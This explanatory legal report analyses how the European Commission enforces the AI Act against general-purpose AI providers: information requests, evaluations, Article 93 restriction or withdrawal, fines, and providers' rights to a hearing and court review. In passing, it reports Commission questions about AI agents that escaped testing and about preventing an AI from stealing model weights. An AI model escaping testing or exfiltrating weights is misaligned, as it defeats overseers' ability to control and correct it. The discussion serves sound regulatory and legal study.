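# Procedural rights and court review in EU enforcement against general-purpose AI providers

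## What can the Commission do to a general-purpose AI provider, and who checks it?

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems in particular uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, and national authorities enforce most of them. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces that chapter. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from the companies that develop these models, test the models, request changes to them or their removal from the EU market, and fine the companies.

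A company facing these powers has a right to be heard, can insist on proportionate treatment and can go to court. The AI Act and its implementing rules set out a fairly full procedure for fines. But for an order to restrict or withdraw a model, which could easily cost more than a fine, the company depends mainly on general principles of EU law and on Article 94, a single sentence that applies rules from another EU law. No court has ruled on any of this yet, so how judges will treat such an order can only be inferred from cases under other laws.

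### The AI Office

The AI Office does the day-to-day supervision. It is part of the Commission, according to the Commission's page about the Office, and has no separate legal existence. Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. Under the articles on information requests and corrective measures, the Commission makes the request, and the AI Office is named only as the body that may open talks with the company first. A decision that AI Office staff prepare is therefore legally a Commission decision, and a company that wants to challenge it sues the Commission.

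The Office is small for the job. Some months before the powers took effect, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Pour Demain, a think tank, judged the projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, provide outside help, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

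### The models, the duties and the Code

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is headquartered. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* gives this threshold.

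General-purpose AI models with systemic risk form a smaller class above this one. A model enters the class when it reaches a defined level of capability or when the Commission designates it (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Act as adopted presumes that a model has the necessary capability once its training passes 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also allows for models that matter because of their impact on the EU market.

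Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and keep the model secure. These risks are large-scale harms: help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of human control over the AI.

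The phrase "assess and mitigate" does not specify how many tests a developer must run or which result should stop a release. The Code of Practice, which the Commission received from independent experts in 2025, supplies much of that detail. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a Safety and Security Framework (safety framework for short). This policy sets out which severe risks the company tracks, what level of capability it treats as dangerous, which safeguards must be in place at that level, and who inside the company decides. Some such policies predate the Code, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

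According to the European Commission's answers to questions about enforcement, most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. A provider that does not sign may show compliance another way. Article 55 does not mention a safety framework, so a Commission official who finds one inadequate must still tie the defect to a duty in the Act.

### From questions to fines

The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. The European Commission describes these as its first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

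The Commission's mildest formal power is to request information. Under *Article 91*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, it can ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires the provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it makes a substantiated case that it needs the information for its work.

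The next step is an evaluation under Article 92, which the AI Office can carry out itself or appoint independent experts to do. The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or further technical means, including source code. Before August 2026, this kind of access was voluntary for developers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Procedural Regulation for short, sets the procedural rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine.

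Article 93 is where the Commission can change what a company does with its model. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* provides for three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission may request that a provider:

- take steps to comply with its general duties;
- implement mitigations, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk;
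- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, such as adding a safeguard, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. The legal provision says "may", and nothing in it entitles a company to the dialogue. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes the dialogue as the usual step before a measure, which may turn out to be the practice.

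Although Article 93 measures are called requests, Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with one. It can also fine a provider for breaching the Act's substantive duties, refusing access to a model, or failing to answer an information request properly. In each case, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (Wilson Sonsini, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with turnover below €500 million, while a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

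For a frontier developer, having to withdraw a model from the EU market under Article 93 may be a heavier sanction than a fine under Article 101, although people tend to treat the fine as the heaviest. Suppose a provider has worldwide turnover above €500 million, so its maximum fine is 3% of that turnover, and it earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, all from one model. The maximum fine would equal 15% of its annual EU revenue, and withdrawing the model would cost it more than that in lost sales after about eight weeks. These numbers are invented and the comparison is rough, because lost revenue is not lost profit and a real company might move its customers to an older model.

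### Hearing, proportionality and the courts

The first right a provider can use is the right to be heard. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the Commission, gives every person this right before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would adversely affect them, and companies can rely on the same principle. In practice, this means a provider learns the case against it while it still has a chance to change the outcome. For fines, the AI Act requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Act sets out no matching procedure for Article 93 measures. Instead, Article 94 imports procedural rights from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which deals with the safety of products such as toys and machinery, and the Charter has to provide any protection that regulation lacks.

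Proportionality limits what the Commission may demand once it has heard the company. EU courts ask whether a measure is suitable for achieving a legitimate aim, whether a less burdensome one would achieve it equally well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. If a model is dangerous only when it acts as an autonomous agent with internet access, an order to switch off that function in the EU would be much easier to defend than an order to withdraw the model. The words "necessary and appropriate" in Article 93 support the same approach, though the article does not rank the measures or require the Commission to try milder ones first.

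The EU courts are the last check on the Commission. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company normally has two months to bring an annulment action, which asks the General Court in Luxembourg to strike down an EU decision. Either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, but only on points of law. The judges have unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. If the Commission has ordered a provider to restrict a model, the judges can annul all or part of the order, but they must leave it to the Commission to write a new one.

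### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers with models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

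The Commission first used the powers in the week of 24 August 2026, though reports differ on the exact date. The best evidence from the Commission itself is an interview with Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for tech sovereignty, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The interview appeared on Wednesday 26 August, and Virkkunen said the first use was that week. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who is therefore well placed to know, gives the date as Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives a later date, 1 September, but that is when the Commission spoke about requests it had already sent.

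The Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to a spokesman cited in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). One set of questions, on copyright and transparency, went to developers that had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal queries. The other set covered safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Only some developers of the most advanced models received requests, because the AI Office was already in close contact with several of them, so the lack of a request did not mean that the Commission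 considered a developer compliant.

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that the Commission could evaluate models, require risk mitigation and, "in extreme cases", restrict, withdraw or recall them, according to an AFP report cited by Cornelißen. The reply got attention as a threat, but it added nothing legally because Article 93 already contained the last three options. Article 93 does not limit them to "extreme cases", so a company could cite Regnier's phrase as a sign of how the Commission sees the power but would struggle to hold the Commission to it in court.

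*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November a group of civil society organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with the full range of powers, up to market removal and fines. By then the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that escaped testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson said it had so far "only sent requests for information". As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was not publicly known to have fined any provider of a general-purpose model or taken an Article 93 measure against one, and no court had ruled on its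 use of these powers.

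## What must the Commission establish before acting on an inadequate safety framework?

To act on an inadequate safety framework, the Commission must show either that the provider breached one of its duties or, for one kind of order, that there is a serious concern about the model. What it must show varies between powers in ways that are hard to justify. On one reading of Article 93, the Commission has to show less to take a model off the market than to demand an extra safeguard.

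### Which duty does a weak framework breach?

The most likely basis for action among the four duties in *Article 55* (AI Act Documents) is point (b), the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. Suppose a framework contains no plan for testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If the company also ran no such tests, it has not assessed the risk, and the gap in the framework is good evidence of that. But the company may have run excellent tests and documented them elsewhere, in which case the framework would be just as weak but the Commission would have no breach to act on. A company with a good framework still breaches point (b) if nobody follows the framework and the risks go unaddressed.

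The other duties are narrower. Point (a) requires the company to evaluate its model with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A framework built around outdated benchmarks suggests a breach, but the Commission would still have to examine the tests the company ran. Points (c) and (d) cover incident reporting and cybersecurity. Here too, a breach depends on what the company does, and the framework is only evidence of that.

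The Act comes closest to requiring a safety framework in Recital 114. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. The European Commission's *Recital 114* also mentions risk-management policies only as an example of how to assess and mitigate risk. The technical documentation described in the European Commission's *Article 53* covers how the company trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, but it does not have to include the company's rules for deciding whether to release the model.

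The Commission must also establish that the risk is systemic, which the Act defines as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread at scale. In a statement published with AI Act Documents' *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to read this narrowly and declare that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that view, a developer whose model is much less capable than the best could answer a complaint about biological misuse by showing that older, freely downloadable models give the same help.

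Models that a company uses only internally are harder still. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Yet Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks that stem from development, and the Commission reads it as applying to the development phase of models intended for the market. If a company never intends to release a model, the Commission would probably have to argue that internal use already counts as placing it on the market. According to the Commission's summary of its guidelines, some internal uses do count, such as processes essential to a product that the company supplies to others.

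### How much the Code counts

Only the Code of Practice requires a framework by name. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework that describes how they assess and reduce systemic risk. METR (2025), which evaluates frontier models, reads this commitment as covering every step from identifying risks to securing the model. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model more dangerous than any they have now.

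The framework's capability levels, which the Code calls risk tiers, must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the current model has reached. The company explains how it decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of the company confirming the framework, so the Commission will usually have a signatory's framework before it opens any inquiry.

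Officials can therefore check a signatory's framework against a fairly exact list, but a missing item is not automatically an infringement. Article 55(2) allows providers to demonstrate compliance by relying on a code or by "alternative adequate means". A signatory that departs from one measure breaks its commitment and loses a convenient way to prove compliance, but it breaks the law only if what it did instead fails to meet Article 55(1). The European Commission maintains that the Code creates no new obligations and does not extend existing ones.

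The Code's official status does not change this. Under Article 56(6) (reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*), the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, assess whether a code is adequate. The Commission may separately approve it by an implementing act, a binding measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. The Commission and the Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission explained before the Code was final that even approval would not create a presumption of conformity, which would require the Commission to start by assuming that the provider complied. Compliance with a European harmonised standard would create that presumption.

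Following the Code does not guarantee safety from enforcement either. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could in theory accept that a signatory had followed every measure and still find a breach of Article 55. But it would have trouble explaining why, because it has endorsed the Code as adequate and told signatories that enforcement would focus on their adherence to it.

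The Code will still influence how officials read the Act. The think tank interface describes it as more or less a compliance manual that shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the law. The Code is also evidence of normal industry practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. If the leading developers all set risk tiers, a company without them will have to explain why it has none. That company does have one good textual argument, because the Act uses "state of the art" in Article 55(1)(a), on evaluation protocols and tools, but not in the duty to mitigate risk in point (b). A signatory's promise to keep its whole framework at the state of the art therefore goes further than the wording of the law.

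A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, must explain more from the start. Under Article 55(2), it "shall demonstrate" alternative means of compliance for the Commission to assess, and the Commission expects it to argue that those means are adequate. It is less clear what happens if the Commission is not persuaded. Submitting nothing arguably breaches Article 55(2) itself. A weak explanation gives the Commission a reason to investigate, but does not prove that the company left a risk unmitigated. In competition cases, the EU courts require the Commission to prove an infringement and give the company the benefit of any doubt, and they would probably do the same before upholding a fine here.

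### What Article 93 requires for each measure

Beyond being "necessary and appropriate", the three Article 93 measures have different conditions, and so does a fine for breaching the Act.

| Power | Breach of a duty? | Evaluation of the model? | Intent or negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to comply, Article 93(1)(a) | Yes, of Article 53 or 54 | No | No |
| Request to mitigate a risk, Article 93(1)(b) | No | Yes | No |
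| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall, Article 93(1)(c) | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Fine for an infringement, Article 101(1)(a) | Yes, of any relevant provision | No | Yes |

Point (a), in the first row, allows the Commission to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It leaves out Article 55, the one article that a weak safety framework is likely to breach. Read literally, point (a) therefore does not allow the Commission to tell a company to assess its systemic risks properly.

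There is a decent case that lawmakers left Article 55 out of point (a) deliberately. Point (b) deals specifically with systemic risk and requires the Commission to evaluate the model first, which point (a) does not. If point (a) also covered Article 55, the Commission could skip the evaluation by describing any safeguard it wanted as a step towards complying with the duty to mitigate. Article 91, on information requests, refers to "Articles 53 and 55", which suggests that the drafters named Article 55 when they wanted to include it. The 2026 Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the Act and left the omission in place, although lawmakers had other priorities at the time and may never have considered it.

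One argument for a drafting mistake is that it is hard to see why anyone would want the results. If a provider kept failing to report serious incidents, in breach of Article 55(1)(c), the Commission could fine it but could not use point (a) to request that it start reporting. A request under point (b) would need an evaluation of the model, which has little to do with whether the provider filed a report. AI Act Documents' *Recital 164* also suggests a mistake, since it envisages enforcing providers' obligations in general through requests for measures and makes no exception for Article 55.

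A court would still find it hard to read "Articles 53 and 54" as "Articles 53, 54 and 55", especially when the company faces a fine for ignoring the request. The Commission might argue that the duty to cooperate with it under Article 53(3) includes fixing an inadequate framework. That argument looks weak because it uses a general duty to get around the specific omission of Article 55. Point (a) is more useful for obtaining evidence. If the technical documentation lacks test results that Article 53 requires, the Commission can request that the provider add them.

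### When an evaluation can begin, and what it must find

The Commission can use point (b) only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. It does not need to find a breach, so it could request more safeguards from a company that does everything Article 55 requires if the model turned out to be more dangerous than anyone expected. The concern must have evidence behind it, and judges would have to decide how much is enough.

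The European Commission's *Article 92* allows an evaluation either to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert (a formal warning from the Scientific Panel). The words "in particular" mean that the Commission can act without an alert. On either ground, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

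The first ground is less useful when a company openly admits the defect. If the company's answers make it obvious that it has no plan for a certain risk, the Commission may already have enough information to assess compliance, and would then not need an evaluation for that purpose. The Commission would do better to rely on the second ground, which does not depend on the quality of the company's answers and fits the question the Commission must answer under point (b).

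The Commission can probably satisfy point (b) by reading documents, but the safety framework alone is not enough. Article 92 concerns evaluations of a model, and a provider would argue that a framework is a company policy, not a model. The Commission would reply that it "may" request access, so access is optional, and an evaluation can consist of studying test results and incident reports. The Commission's argument seems stronger. But a framework describes what a company plans to do with its models in general, so reading it cannot show what a particular model can do. At least some of the evidence has to come from the model, through either the company's tests or the Commission's own.

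The Procedural Regulation gives the Commission broad powers to run its own tests. Access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and to every level of access that the provider's employees have. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue about the company's internal testing, safeguards and procedures. A framework is an obvious subject for those talks, even though the Act does not require one.

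### Can the Commission restrict a model without an evaluation?

Point (c), on restriction, withdrawal and recall, contains no condition of its own. It can be read in three ways, all inferred from the text.

On the broadest reading, point (c) is independent of the other points, and the Commission need only show that the measure is necessary and appropriate. The drafters required an evaluation in point (b) but not in point (c), perhaps so that the Commission could move quickly. But this reading makes the most severe measure the easiest to justify. The Commission would need an evaluation to request a better filter against questions about weapons, but could request the model's withdrawal after reading a policy document.

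A second reading ties point (c) to the other two, so that the Commission can restrict a model only where it could also act under point (a) or (b). This removes the first problem but creates another, because point (a) covers Article 53 and not Article 55. The Commission could in principle withdraw a model over a missing copyright policy without evaluating the model, but it would need an evaluation before withdrawing one over a plain failure to mitigate a biological risk. This reading also adds words that are not in the text.

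The third reading depends on what the measure must be "necessary" for. Recital 164 suggests that the purpose is to enforce providers' obligations, since it presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways of doing so. The Commission would then have to show a breach of some duty, possibly one under Article 55, but would not always need an evaluation. Documents could be enough if they proved the breach, for instance if a company's own records showed that it released a model without doing anything about a serious danger its tests had found.

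The third reading is probably the most defensible, since it keeps point (c) separate and still requires the Commission to prove something specific. A court could also prefer the second because withdrawals can be costly. It is much less likely to accept the first if the only evidence is a poorly written framework. The Commission can avoid the argument by evaluating the model before it uses point (c), and cautious lawyers would advise this unless the danger were urgent. In urgent cases, the Procedural Regulation allows interim measures based on a prima facie infringement, meaning one that appears to exist on first examination.

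The meaning of "withdrawal" and "recall" is a little uncertain for models, because Article 3 defines both terms only for AI systems. By analogy, withdrawal would mean stopping further supply, and recall would mean getting the model back from businesses that use it or disabling it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can do both, but one that has published the weights can only stop offering the download, because it has no way to retrieve the copies.

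### Proving an infringement for a fine

The European Commission can fine a provider under Article 101 for breaching Article 55 without evaluating its model, but it must prove that the breach was intentional or negligent. If the documents alone prove that the provider failed to assess a risk, the Commission could fine it for that failure, but could not request a safeguard under Article 93(1)(b) until it had evaluated the model.

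The Commission must show at least negligence before it can fine a developer, but this requirement may not be very demanding. In competition law, where fines also require intent or negligence, the Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that a company could not escape a fine because its lawyers had wrongly told it that its conduct was legal. It was enough that the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was anticompetitive. By analogy, a developer that knew its model posed a serious risk and left it unaddressed would struggle to avoid a fine by blaming its lawyers' reading of Article 55. A developer that tested carefully and missed a danger nobody else had foreseen would have a much better defence, but the Commission could still send it an Article 93 request, because measures under that article do not depend on fault.

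### Are the duties too vague to punish?

A fined company would almost certainly argue that "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" is too vague to support a penalty. Article 49 of the Charter requires the law to define offences and penalties in advance, and the EU courts have applied that principle to competition fines. In *Könecke* (1984), an agricultural case, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. The company could add that no harmonised standard specifies how much mitigation is enough, and that the Code itself describes finding the most effective safety methods as an evolving challenge.

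The case law supports this argument less than one might expect. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged an EU directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The Court upheld the directive because the concept was familiar in national legal systems and could be given a workable meaning. *AC-Treuhand* (2015) is even less helpful to a developer. The Commission had fined a consultancy for helping other companies run cartels, although the consultancy did not trade in the markets concerned and the EU courts had not yet ruled on such conduct at the time. The Court held that the firm should have foreseen the risk, if necessary by taking legal advice. A frontier developer has expert lawyers, a detailed Code to consult and regular contact with the AI Office, so judges would probably expect at least as much foresight from it.

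An attack on Article 55 as a whole would therefore probably fail, but a narrower argument has better prospects. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court accepted that the Commission may not punish past conduct under a new interpretation of the law that the company could not reasonably have foreseen. If the Commission fined a company that had not signed the Code for lacking a feature that only the Code mentions, the company could fairly complain that it had no warning from the Act. The argument would be much weaker if the company had not tested for biological misuse at all, since recital 110 of the Act mentions that kind of risk. Novelty can also reduce a fine without cancelling it. When the Commission first penalised AC-Treuhand, in 2003, it set the fine at only €1,000 because its approach was new.

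The vagueness of a provider's original duty matters least when the provider ignores a specific request. Once the Commission has lawfully told a provider to add a certain safeguard by a certain date, the provider knows what it has to do, and a fine under Article 101(1)(c) for failing to do it need not rest on the vaguer duty. The Commission therefore has a good reason to start with an Article 93 request when it is unsure whether a court would find the original duty clear enough.

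### Example: a framework with no stopping point

Suppose a signatory released a model in 2026. Its framework describes tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons and states that senior managers will "weigh the results" before each release, but it does not identify any result that would make them stop the release.

This departs from the Code, which requires measurable tiers and a decision based on them. Whether it also breaches the Act depends on what the company's tests showed and what safeguards it applied. If the tests showed little danger and the company had strong safeguards anyway, it assessed and mitigated the risk, and the missing threshold is a flaw in a document. If the tests showed that the model gave substantial help to novices and the managers released it without further protection, the company probably breached Article 55(1)(b) by leaving the risk unmitigated.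 The missing threshold would help explain how that happened and might support a finding of negligence.

The Commission would start by using Article 91 to request the test results and a record of the release decision. Under Article 93(1)(a), it could request that the company complete its technical documentation, but not that it adopt a threshold, because that provision does not cover Article 55. Before making a request under Article 93(1)(b), it would need to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern. It could then request a filter or tighter access controls. A request for a written stopping rule is more doubtful, because such a rule might reduce the risk from the company's next model, while the evaluation concerns the model already on the market.

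The Commission would find it hard to defend a withdrawal under point (c) if it could point only to the missing threshold. Records showing that the company released the model despite dangerous results might be enough on the third reading, but on the second the Commission would need its evaluation first. It could impose a fine under Article 101(1)(a) based on the same records without an evaluation, but it would have to prove both the breach and the company's fault.

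The Commission can get a written threshold most easily if the company offers one. During a structured dialogue under Article 93, the company could commit to measurable tiers and agree not to release any model that crosses one until stronger safeguards are in place. If the Commission accepts this as a mitigation measure for a systemic risk, it can make the commitment binding by decision, without first proving that the old framework broke the law.

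## What must a company be told, and how must it be heard, before changes are ordered?

The Commission must normally give a provider at least ten working days to respond before asking for a change to a model, and it must state exact grounds when it acts. Both rules come from Article 18 of the Market Surveillance Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which Article 94 of the AI Act applies to providers "mutatis mutandis", meaning with the necessary changes.

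Article 18 does not specify what the company is entitled to see before it responds. The Charter fills most of this gap, but only in general terms. A provider would therefore have to argue for rights that the AI Act grants outright to the same company when the Commission investigates its chatbot.

### The steps in Article 18

Under the last paragraph of Article 18, the authority must first let the company be heard within "an appropriate period of not less than 10 working days". Because the period must be appropriate, the minimum will sometimes be too short. For example, a company that has to rerun a month of safety tests would have good grounds to ask for longer. Article 18 does not require a meeting, and EU law does not generally entitle a company to speak in person, so the Commission can insist on written comments.

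An authority may act without a prior hearing only if urgency makes one impossible. The urgency must relate to health, safety or another public interest that the legislation protects. The authority must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review its action.

The measure must state "the exact grounds on which it is based". A request for a new safeguard under Article 93(1)(b) would have to identify the systemic risk, the evaluation results that raised serious concern, and why the safeguard is expected to help. A letter stating only that the company's safety framework is inadequate would not meet this requirement, because the company could not tell from it what to fix or contest.

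Finally, the authority must send the measure to the company without delay and tell it which remedies it has and when they expire. In *Guérin automobiles* (1999), the Court of Justice held that EU institutions need not inform people about remedies unless a specific provision requires it. Article 94 applies such a provision to providers of general-purpose models.

### Adapting a rule written for national authorities

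Article 18 was written with national authorities in mind, not the Commission. Recital 9 of the regulation makes the member states responsible for enforcing product rules, and recital 27 has them designate their own authorities. Article 18 accordingly refers to remedies "under the law of the Member State concerned". A company cannot ask a Belgian court to annul a Commission decision, so the Commission would instead have to tell it about the annulment action and the two-month limit for bringing one.

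Most of the other changes are just as mechanical. "Market surveillance authorities" becomes "the Commission", and the public interests that can justify urgency become those the AI Act protects, including protection against systemic risks. The prompt review after an urgent measure is less satisfactory once adapted, because the Commission would be reviewing its own decision, probably with the same AI Office staff who prepared it. Neither Article 18 nor Article 94 requires it to involve anyone new.

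Adapting Article 18 should not allow the Commission to shorten the ten days. The Commission might also argue that a model can change or spread faster than a physical product. But adaptation covers only changes that the new setting makes necessary, and Article 18 already has an exception for cases that cannot wait, so shortening the period is unnecessary.

### Which acts trigger the right?

Article 18 applies to "any measure, decision or order", whereas its predecessor, Article 21 of Regulation 765/2008, covered only measures that restricted, withdrew or recalled a product. Read literally, the new wording could cover almost everything the AI Office sends a company, but that reading is implausible.

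An Article 93 measure is the clearest case, though the Commission could object on the basis of the text. Article 93 only allows it to "request" measures, which the provider then takes, while Article 18 is about measures that an authority takes. But *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on legal powers to halt AI systems, points out that a provider that ignores the request can be fined under Article 101(1)(c). The request therefore affects the provider much as an order would. Recital 164, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also mentions requests to restrict or withdraw a model shortly before it presents Article 18 as a safeguard. If Article 18 did not cover those requests, Article 94 would have no obvious purpose.

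A demand for access to a model for an evaluation is a harder case. The European Commission's Procedural Regulation calls it a "decision", which fits the wording of Article 18. The demand can also hurt the company, because the Commission may ask for the weights, the most valuable thing a frontier developer owns, and may require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

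On the other side, the Court of Justice held in *National Panasonic* (1980) that the Commission did not have to hear a company before ordering a competition inspection, because the inspection only gathered facts and the company could defend itself before any finding against it. The Commission would make the same argument about access to a model. But one practical reason for surprise inspections, that the company might destroy evidence, has little force here, because a developer cannot easily hide what a released model can do. A court could reasonably accept or reject the Commission's argument. Whether or not the law required it, a sensible Commission would let the company comment on the security arrangements before the company handed over model weights.

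The provider does have a narrower right at this stage. If the Commission appoints outside experts to run the evaluation, the Procedural Regulation allows the provider to submit reasoned objections to their independence or qualifications, but it does not require the Commission to wait for them before the experts start.

The case for a hearing before a simple information request is weak. Article 91 already requires the Commission to explain the legal basis and purpose of its questions, and the company can object in its reply. Waiting two weeks to discuss whether to send the request would slow supervision and give the company little extra protection.

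The last candidate, a decision making a provider's commitments binding, falls within the wording of Article 18, but a hearing would matter only if the Commission wanted to bind the provider to terms it had not offered.

### What the Charter adds

Article 41 of the Charter (European Union, 2016) covers the right to be heard, access to one's file and the administration's duty to give reasons. These rights bind the Commission regardless of what Article 94 covers. Mendes and Eckes (2011) quote case law holding that no legislative provision can exclude or restrict the right to be heard, and that the right applies even where existing legislation takes no account of it.

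In *Lisrestal*, the leading case (reproduced by Lexploria, 1996), the Commission had reduced European Social Fund training grants to Portuguese companies. It argued that it dealt with the Portuguese authorities and had no direct relationship with the companies. The Court of Justice rejected this argument and held that the right to be heard applies "even in the absence of any rules governing the proceedings". Since reducing a subsidy triggered the right, removing a company's access to the EU market surely would too.

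The case also helps with the biggest omission in Article 18, which requires exact grounds in the final measure but does not specify what the company must receive before its hearing. A company cannot usefully respond to a case it has not seen. In *Lisrestal and others v Commission* (1994), the judgment under appeal, the court had required that the person be able to comment on the evidence the Commission relied on against them. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in 2011, after the EU Council kept the People's Mojahedin Organisation of Iran on its list of terrorist groups. In a passage that Lexploria reproduces, the Court held that the Council should in principle have disclosed the incriminating evidence before it decided.

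For an AI model, disclosing the evidence means giving the company more than a summary. If the Commission tested the model with logging switched off, the company does not know which questions the testers asked, how often they tried, which version they used or how they scored the answers. Without those details, it can check almost nothing about a statement that the model "provided substantial assistance with pathogen design in 30% of attempts". Neither Article 92 nor the Procedural Regulation requires the Commission to give the company an evaluation report. The company's best argument for getting the test details is therefore the case law, but how much detail the case law requires for such evidence is an open question.

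*Technische Universität München* (1991) is the closest precedent. A German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, and the Commission refused after a group of experts advised that a European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. The applicable rules gave the university no chance to address the experts or the Commission. The Court nevertheless held that the university should have been able to put its case and, where necessary, comment on the documents used, and declared the decision invalid. A developer could rely on this judgment if the Commission accepted its evaluators' findings without letting the developer answer them. But the dispute was about one microscope, and the Court did not have to decide how much raw test data an authority must hand over.

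The provider would probably also want the rest of the file, including results that favoured it. Under the Procedural Regulation, a company gets access to the file only after it has received preliminary findings in a fining case. The Commission may argue that a provider facing only an Article 93 measure is therefore not entitled to access, but those rules cover fining proceedings, and a Commission regulation cannot take away a Charter right. The provider should ask for the documents explicitly, because in *Bank Melli Iran* (2009), a sanctions case, the General Court held that an institution that has disclosed sufficiently precise information has to grant access to the non-confidential documents in its file only on request.

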